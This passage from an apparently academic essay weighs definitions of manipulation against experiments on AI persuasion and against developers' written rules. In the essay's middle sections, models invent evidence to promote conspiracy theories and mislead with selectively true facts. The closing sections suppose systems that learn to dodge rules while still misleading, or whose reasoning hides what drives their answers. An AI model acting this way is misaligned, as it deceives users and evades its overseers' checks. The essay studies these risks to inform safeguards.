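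The study therefore shows that two proxies, cues and how far people moved, can diverge, but it doesn't show that the two definitions do. Suppose messages with cues always moved people 20 points away from the views they would endorse, and messages without cues always moved them 20 points closer. Means-based and effect-based accounts would then agree about every message, but a study that measured only how far people moved would find no relation between cues and effects, because everyone moved by 20 points.

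### Facts as the main source of persuasion

Experiments that assign techniques at random give better evidence of what changes people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 language models were with 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. One prompt was simply to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to connect its position with moral values, or to provide a lot of facts and evidence.

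The prompt that asked for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple prompt. The prompt that appealed to moral values did worse than the simple one. Across all experimental conditions, differences in the number of checkable claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found similar evidence. When the researchers limited the AI's throughput, roughly how much it could say, it was no more persuasive than the human experts. The number of claims also helped predict which human persuaders did best.

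These findings are a problem for predicting effects from manipulative cues, because the most effective technique is not one of the eight cues. El-Sayed and colleagues would call that technique rational persuasion if the facts are relevant and the reasoning is sound.

Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. The prompt that asked for facts made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive but less accurate. Only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate under that prompt, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts.

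The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. That is a weak test, since its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, they found no evidence that more inaccurate claims meant more persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. The models may have made false claims because they were trying to say so much. The false claims still matter on a means-based account, because someone who reasons carefully from invented figures is in much the same position as the sales staff whose manager has a fake gun.

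Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found further evidence that facts are what change people's minds. In their experiments, an AI system argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and the researchers removed possible causes of its success one at a time. The system remained effective when they instructed it to inform people rather than persuade them. Its effect fell substantially only when they instructed it to persuade without facts or arguments.

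In another condition, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. This made little difference to how much their beliefs changed. On the hidden-influence view, disclosing the aim of a conversation could therefore change whether the conversation counts as manipulation without much changing its effect on beliefs.

### Limiting a model to accurate claims

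If false claims are a by-product, a model that must stick to the truth might persuade people almost as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied this with Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They randomly assigned participants to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, arguing for the theories raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against them lowered it by 12.9.

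In the next study, the prompt required GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories was still about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The share of clearly false claims in the arguments for the theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent.

Some of this reduction came from the 14.8 per cent of conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory but failed to, often arguing against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as it had been without the instruction. The two studies used separately recruited samples, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. But a difference between the samples would not easily explain why the instruction weakened arguments for the theories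 and left arguments against them about as strong.

The accuracy instruction was useful, but truthful claims could still mislead people. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations where the arguments for a theory had the most accurate claims, belief in it rose by 5.1 points in the study with the instruction and by 11.5 points in the one without it. A model can mislead people with true claims, which researchers call paltering, by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or combining claims so that they imply something false. Sunstein's example of an airline ticket for "just $199" works in a similar way.

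A further study in the same paper compared newer models, all of which had permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three models mostly complied:

| Model | Clearly false claims when promoting a theory | Average rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 points |
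| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 points |

Of these three models, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect. This suggests that the number of false claims in a model's output is a poor predictor of how much it will influence people. The models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that lying is ineffective.

The same study found that beliefs and conduct can respond differently. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by at most 8.8 points after a model argued for it. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap in finance, where Gemini strongly affected how people divided their money but not whether they asked for a financial adviser.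 An effect-based account has to specify which effects count, because the same message could count as manipulative when judged by its effect on beliefs but not when judged by its effect on conduct.

### An experiment that would compare the definitions

The conspiracy studies come closer than the Gemini study to testing an effect-based account, because a fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. A message that increased belief in them probably moved most people further from what they would think after seeing the evidence. The researchers also measured belief after a correction, in which they told participants that the model had misled them and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. One participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. This person's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o invented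 evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

If 10 is the view this person would endorse on reflection, the first conversation moved them from 39 points away from it to 89. But the final rating may not be a good measure of what someone would endorse, because the participant had just learned of a deception and the second conversation argued for only one side. In the first study, average belief after the correction was 5.8 points below where it had started. This could be because people had learned something or because they overreacted to being misled.

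A better experiment would be Tarsney's proposed test with the cues assigned at random. For example, researchers could ask people how much of a £100 payment they would give to a charity:

1. Participants read a short description of the charity and say how much they would give.
2. They read a message about it. All the messages that argue for giving contain the same facts, but half of them, chosen at random, also try to make readers feel guilty about something that is not their fault. The messages that argue against giving vary in the same way, with an undeserved appeal to fear in place of guilt.
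3. Participants decide again how much to give.
4. They see the charity's accounts and the best public arguments on both sides, take as long as they need, and say how much they think they should have given at step 3.

Another group would not read the message, to show how much people's answers change without it and whether reading it affects their later reflection. Researchers could then compare judgments of manipulation based on means with those based on effects.

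Suppose one participant would have given £40, gives £70 after the message that makes her feel guilty, and decides on reflection that £80 would have been right. The message brought her £30 closer to the gift she endorses. On Tarsney's account, a message that tended to have this effect would not be manipulative, but on Noggle's it would be if its writer knew that the guilt was undeserved. Another participant would also have given £40, and gives £60 after the message that doesn't use guilt. He settles on £30 when he learns how much the charity spends on salaries, which the message left out. Although this message contains no cue on the list, it moved him from £10 to £30 away from the gift he endorses.

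The researchers could count how often the two tests disagree in this way. If they rarely did, the choice of definition would matter little in practice for messages like these, but if they often did, anyone who wanted to prevent manipulation would have to choose between the tests. The results would not show which to choose, because someone who thinks an undeserved guilt trip is manipulative however well it turns out has no reason to change her mind when most donors are glad they gave. The experiment also could not test an influencer-based account, because two fundraisers who sent the same message for different reasons would get the same results.

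## Whether rules on a system's outputs can specify non-manipulation

If two fundraisers send the same letter for different reasons, and only one of them is manipulating donors, no output rule can classify both correctly, because it must treat identical letters alike. A rule that permits the letter is unsound because it allows the manipulation, and a rule that forbids it is incomplete because it also excludes the honest appeal.

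The sender's reasons are only one of the things that can differ while the words stay the same. Whether an influence is manipulative may depend on four factors:

- the output, meaning the words, pictures or sounds that reach a person
- the process behind the output, such as a speaker's intentions or what developers rewarded in training
- the target's beliefs, feelings and values, and how she responds
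- the context, such as what evidence is available, what people expect in that situation, and what she would have done otherwise

An output rule tests only the output, so it can fully specify non-manipulation only if the other three factors make no difference. If the same output is manipulative in one case and innocent in another, it belongs neither inside nor outside N, the set of non-manipulative outputs, so no set of permitted outputs can match N.

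Klenk gives the example of a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." If the company's testing led it to use this sentence because users who feel ashamed open the app more often, that would be manipulation on Klenk's account. It might not be if the designers had chosen the sentence to make users notice a real reason to eat differently. The target matters too. Shame would be badly misplaced in a user recovering from an eating disorder, but perhaps not in one who had spent his flatmates' rent money on the meal. A user who had asked the assistant to talk like a cartoon drill sergeant would probably take the remark as a joke.

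This argument applies only when the other factors vary. A station display that can show only the next ten departures, in order of time, gives everyone the same information for the same reason, so a rule about what it shows might come close to fully specifying non-manipulation. Such a rule is much harder to write for a chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone.

### What each account depends on

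Every account of manipulation gives the output some role, because the system influences the target through its output. The table shows how the main accounts depend on the other three factors.

| Account | Process | Target | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Who arranged the influence, and why | What she notices and understands | What people can normally assume |
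| Insufficient deliberation (Sunstein, 2016) | No | How far it engages her deliberation | How much reflection the decision needs |
| Worse deliberation (Hanna, Renzo) | Whether the influencer acted intentionally | How well she responds to reasons | Facts that give her objective reasons |
| Attempt to cause a faulty mental state (Noggle, 1996) | The influencer's aim and standards | Only as the influencer sees her | Only as the influencer sees it |
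| Mistake Account (Noggle, 2025) | Unclear from the short definition | Whether she makes a mistake | What the situation calls for |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Why the influencer used this method | In one version, whether she sees a reason | Little |
| Falling short of ideals (Barnhill) | No | Her state of mind and her interests | Whether such a failing usually harms people, or will this time |
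| Misleadingness (Tarsney) | No | What she does and what she would endorse | Public evidence, and what she would otherwise have chosen |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Intention, and for whose sake | Her vulnerability and the effect on her | Whether people expect such influence |

None of these accounts depends on the output alone. To apply Klenk's account, a checker would need evidence about how a system came to produce its messages, which a company could examine before releasing the system. Tarsney's requires evidence about the people who receive the messages, which an outsider could collect even if the company kept its training methods secret.

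Noggle's examples of the psychologist and the starving children show that the same techniques can be innocent. They count against defining manipulation as the use of certain techniques, regardless of who uses them and on whom, though that definition would avoid all three factors. The manipulative cues in the Gemini study also depend on context, because recognising "excessive" fear requires knowledge of the situation.

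### Rules that developers have written

In 2021 Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a truthfulness standard under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". Their definition, which Tarsney quotes, covers statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as "unacceptably likely to be false". The standard is close to a pure output rule because applying it requires knowledge of the world and of what current systems can do, but not of the listener or of anyone's intentions. It excuses errors that no current system could have caught, so it is more lenient than a rule against saying anything false, but it becomes stricter as systems improve.

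Evans and colleagues gave several reasons for holding AI systems to higher standards than people. AI systems might be able to meet such standards consistently, a right to lie may matter less for them than for humans, and monitoring them could be much cheaper.

Evans and colleagues also proposed truthfulness amplification, a way for users to protect themselves from misleading truths. A user could ask the system whether she would change her mind after researching the topic for a day, or whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. A system that avoids negligent falsehoods would have to give a reasonably honest answer. This is ingenious because it uses a rule about truth to test the effect of a conversation, and the question about a day's research is very close to Tarsney's own standard.

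Tarsney thinks the idea is useful but not a reliable safeguard, and he notes that Evans and colleagues did not claim it was. People who receive advertisements or campaign messages often can't ask questions. A capable system might discourage the right questions by building unearned trust, or find answers that mislead without being negligently false. The system would also have to predict what a particular user would conclude after a day's research, and it could get this wrong even when trying to be truthful.

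Developers' current documents require much more than truthfulness. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations, make good arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or use something like a bribe to convince people that a claim is true.

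This clause concerns means, but the word "attempt" also brings in intent. An attempt can violate the clause even if it doesn't change anyone's choice or do any harm. A neighbouring clause on transparency, which forbids hidden agendas, concerns intent. The clause on deception depends partly on the target, because Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that the person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening.

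The clause on manipulation depends on what Claude was attempting, which a reader can't directly observe in a transcript, so strictly speaking it is not an output rule. Anthropic doesn't present it as a mechanical test either. The company generally prefers to cultivate judgment, and thinks clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. It has a short list of hard constraints, on matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, that Claude must obey whatever anyone tells it. Manipulation is not on that list, although Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint.

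The constitution also explicitly takes context into account. Its honesty norms cover only Claude's own sincere assertions, so Claude may write a one-sided persuasive essay for a user who asks for one. Claude would mislead the user if it presented the same essay as its own balanced opinion. If the user sent the essay to someone else to manipulate them, Claude's help would fall under the constitution's norms on avoiding harm, not its honesty norms.

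OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, said that models should help users make "their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The word "agenda" makes this a clause about intent. *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version, includes a red-line principle against using the company's models for manipulation. This principle covers how people use a model and does not specify which messages count as manipulative.

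OpenAI published a new version of its AI model guidelines on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the document is organised around five values, including human agency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the changes include principles for strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. These principles concern effects, but they describe what a model should promote rather than what would count as manipulation.

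The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the red-line principles did not change, and quotes a new passage that resembles Tarsney's standard. Under this passage, the model should look beyond a user's immediate request and consider what he might think if he knew more or had longer to reflect. For instance, someone about to send an angry email might later regret it. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

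That last condition makes the new passage stricter than Tarsney's definition in one respect. Suppose the model got the user to delete the email by falsely claiming that the recipient was ill. If the user would have endorsed deleting it on reflection, Tarsney would call the claim deceptive but not manipulative. The passage seems to forbid such steering even without a falsehood, because the model would be acting on its own prediction of what the user would endorse instead of helping him reflect.

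### Only true statements and sound arguments

Suppose a developer rejected these flexible standards and adopted a very strict rule: offer only true statements and sound arguments. (In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. This is a different sense of the word from a sound rule.)

If Gorin is right, Green and the speaker in "Trust Me" manipulate people without breaking the rule, so the rule is unsound. It remains unsound even if a defender of the mistake theory points to the audience's false beliefs, because Green and the speaker produce those beliefs without stating them. Anyone defending the rule would have to deny that either of them manipulates anyone, and would then also have to deny that Dr Rasmussin's accurate figure for deaths is manipulative.

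Some true statements mislead because of what they suggest. Tarsney imagines a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under his plan, when he knows that everyone will. He also imagines a news channel that keeps reporting crimes by members of one group, to suggest that the group commits crimes at an unusually high rate. In an older example, the Delphic oracle told Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he went to war with the Persians, and the war destroyed his own empire.

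The developer could also forbid misleading suggestions and selective emphasis, as Anthropic does. This is an improvement, but whether a selection of facts is misleading depends on who receives it. A criminologist who already knows the crime rates could watch the news channel all day without forming a false belief about them. A checker would therefore need to know something about the audience.

Emphasis can also be kind. Anthropic gives the example of a user whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it could point out that hindsight gives people a clarity they didn't have at the time, and that the user's grief reflects how much they cared. If the vet who missed the illness said the same things to discourage a complaint, the words would be just as true and leave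 out the same facts, but they would look manipulative. A rule on emphasis would therefore have to permit both sets of remarks or forbid both.

The strict rule also has trouble with anything that isn't a statement or an argument. Gorin borrows an example from Cave in which a man is on his way to a play he doesn't want to see. He deliberately sets off his companion's compulsive tendency to check the stove, and she turns back. He could have done this by asking, "Are you sure you turned the stove off?" A question is neither true nor false. If the rule permits questions, it permits this one, but if it forbids them, it also stops a system from helping a forgetful user who really has left the stove on.

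The rule is also incomplete because it bars apt emotional appeals that aren't statements or arguments, such as a photograph that helps a smoker take seriously a danger he already knows about. It bars much ordinary advice as well. A doctor who recommends a drug because it has helped most similar patients is giving good evidence, but her argument is not logically sound, since the drug may not help this patient. The developer could also permit strong evidence and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. These changes would make the rule more complete, but a checker would then have to look beyond the output to learn what other evidence exists and how the appeal relates to the listener's situation.

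### Replies in defence of output rules

One reply is that a duty governs what a speaker does, not everything that follows. A pharmacist who dispenses a medicine correctly has done nothing wrong if the customer has an unpredictable reaction. Similarly, a system that gives a careful and accurate answer has arguably not manipulated a user who misunderstands it for some private reason.

Anthropic's hard constraints work this way. They restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent the same harm by every available means. Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing, and it could unknowingly contribute to a disaster without breaking one. Anthropic accepts bad results in some unusual cases in exchange for predictability.

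This reply works well against effects that nobody could foresee. But it assumes that manipulation is about the influencer's conduct, which someone who accepts Tarsney's account has no reason to agree with. It also doesn't show that conduct and output are the same. The vet and Claude produce the same words, but the vet is protecting himself, while Claude is comforting someone.

Not knowing how a particular person will react is also a weaker excuse for a system that talks to millions of people than for a pharmacist. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and treat its answer as a policy for all of them. If an alarming answer would foreseeably lead 50 of them to a choice they would regret, a duty of reasonable care would have to take some account of that effect, even though nobody can say in advance which 50 it will be.

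Another reply is that an attempt is enough for manipulation. The target's response then doesn't matter, so Irving's guilt-tripping voicemail is manipulative even if Tonya deletes it unheard. This reply assumes an influencer-based account, or Noggle's 1996 definition. But it makes the process behind the output more important, since that process shows whether the speaker was attempting to manipulate anyone.

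Some AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, which might give investigators evidence of an attempt to manipulate. If the reasoning contained a plan to make the user feel guilty about something that was not her fault, investigators would have good reason to suspect one. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but investigators would need evidence that a particular system achieved this. If a system's reasoning often left out what affected its answers, the absence of such a plan would be only weak evidence that it had not tried to manipulate the user.

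A defender of output rules might also give up on completeness and make the rule deliberately too strict, forbidding any output that might manipulate someone and accepting that the system will sometimes withhold an innocent remark. Klenk describes similar reasoning behind the broad definition of manipulation by Kenton and colleagues, based on the assumption that covering more phenomena makes a design safer. He objects that such a definition may burden a design with too many requirements and obscure what manipulation is.

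How well an over-strict rule works depends on how much the system needs to say. A bank could forbid its loan chatbot to mention a customer's family and lose little. But a general assistant would have to avoid every sentence that could manipulate somebody for some reason, including a reminder about a promise or a question about a stove. Anthropic warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, because it may deny someone information or support she needs. On Cohen's account, even withholding the information could be manipulation. So over-strictness can bring a rule closer to being sound in a narrow setting, on almost any account of manipulation, but it can't guarantee a sound rule for general conversation.

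A bolder version of this reply would define manipulation, for design purposes, as breaking the rule, which would make the rule a full specification by definition. Klenk distinguishes two standards for judging such a definition. On the narrow standard, a definition is good if it covers all and only cases of manipulation. On the broad standard, practical and moral reasons also count, such as whether engineers can use the definition. He doesn't decide between them, but he points out that a badly chosen definition can leave designers solving the wrong problem. If users still complained of guilt trips that the rule allowed, the company's definition of the word would not address their complaint.

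The most promising reply is to extend the rules beyond single messages. A rule that covers whole conversations could prohibit spreading a misleading argument over twenty accurate answers. It could also take account of what users reveal. If a user has mentioned a compulsive need to check her stove, the rule might forbid the system to bring it up without good reason. Using such information helps most with accounts on which manipulation depends on the target, such as Barnhill's or Tarsney's, but only if users reveal enough about themselves. The rule would still miss the speaker in "Trust Me", whose two months of conversation contain only good advice.

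Developers can also make rules about training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec includes commitments about the company's intentions in training and deployment, such as "No other objectives". A developer could go further and promise never to reward a model for how long it keeps people talking. On Klenk's account, such a promise would matter more than most rules about wording, because it would affect why the system chooses one message over another. The promise would not be enough on its own, because a model can also learn manipulative behaviour from the human writing that developers train it to imitate.

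If someone could check the training, rules on training and whole conversations might together come close to fully specifying non-manipulation on an influencer-based account. On an effect-based account, they are still proxies for the effect on the user, because two people can say the same things to the same system and leave with different mistakes. Either way, a defender who adds these rules has given up the claim that rules on outputs are enough, since a checker now also needs the user's side of the conversation and the training records.

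### What a proxy is worth

An output rule can still be worth having if it prevents enough manipulation. The following invented numbers use an effect-based measure, on which a conversation distorts a choice if it leads someone away from the choice she would endorse on reflection.

Suppose a system has 1,000 conversations and breaks an output rule in 100 of them. Twenty of those 100 conversations (20 per cent) distort a choice, as do 72 of the other 900 (8 per cent), for a total of 92. If the developer enforces the rule perfectly, and the 100 conversations then distort choices at the same 8 per cent rate as the rest, the total falls to 80, so the rule has prevented 12 of the 92 distorted choices.

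In general, let s be the share of conversations that break the rule, b the rate of distortion in those conversations, and r the rate in the rest:

Distortion before enforcement = sb + (1 − s)r

Distortion after enforcement = r

Reduction = s(b − r)

| Invented case | Distortion when the system breaks the rule | Distortion in the rest | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak proxy | 20% | 8% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
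| Strong proxy | 60% | 1% | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| Weak proxy, with optimisation under the rule | 20% | 8%, rising to 10% | 9.2% | 10.0% |

In all three cases, the system breaks the rule in 10 per cent of conversations before enforcement. With the weak proxy, a conversation that breaks the rule is two and a half times as likely to distort a choice as one that keeps it. A researcher who found this difference might reasonably call the forbidden techniques a warning sign. Yet 72 of the 92 distorted choices come from conversations that keep the rule, because those conversations are nine times as common. With the strong proxy, 60 of the 69 distorted choices come from conversations that break the rule, so enforcement removes most of the distortion.

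With the weak proxy, 80 of the 100 conversations the rule forbids were not distorting anyone's choice. The developer has to change all 100 to prevent 12 distorted choices. That may be worth doing if the changes are small, such as removing a false claim about a deadline, but not if they make the system stop giving people warnings they need.

The third case shows how a rule could increase distortion. Suppose the developer trains the system to increase sales while penalising it for guilt trips, scare stories and false claims. Training will favour whichever permitted messages sell best. If carefully selected facts sell more when they mislead, the system may come to use them more often, even in conversations that would never have broken the rule. The rise from 8 to 10 per cent is an assumption, but it is enough to push distortion above its original level. For this to happen, the remaining rate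 needs only to pass 9.2 per cent with the weak proxy, but would have to rise from 1 per cent to more than 6.9 per cent with the strong one.

Anthropic raises a related worry about narrow rules. If developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs. A system penalised only for recognisable guilt trips might likewise learn merely to avoid looking manipulative. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens.

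The calculation also assumes that conversations that break the rule would become as safe as the others if the system kept it. They may not, because a system may be more likely to break the rule when a subject is sensitive or a user is vulnerable. If 15 per cent of the corrected conversations still distort a choice, the overall rate of distortion with the weak proxy falls only to 8.7 per cent.

Perfect enforcement is unrealistic too. If the developer stops only half of the breaches, the overall rate falls to 8.6 per cent. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how well 16 other models followed developers' written standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, with lower scores on some important points, including avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, and the scores don't measure what proportion of manipulative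 messages a rule would stop. But CNA reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 Model Spec.

The value of a proxy also depends on which account of manipulation is right. Suppose the rule forbids undeserved guilt trips, and the system uses one in each of the 100 offending conversations. On a means-based account that counts every undeserved guilt trip as manipulation, perfect enforcement prevents 100 cases of manipulation, including the 80 that distorted no choice. On Klenk's account, we can't tell from the table how many cases it prevents, because the figures don't show why the system chose its messages.

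A developer who counted only breaches of the rule would see them fall from 10 per cent to zero in all three cases, including the one in which distortion increased. To tell the cases apart, the developer would have to measure distortion in conversations that follow the rule. The developer would need about 3,200 conversations before the change and another 3,200 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 10 per cent, by a standard statistical calculation. If each participant spent an hour with the evidence before saying what she endorsed, testing one rule on one system would take about 6,400 hours.
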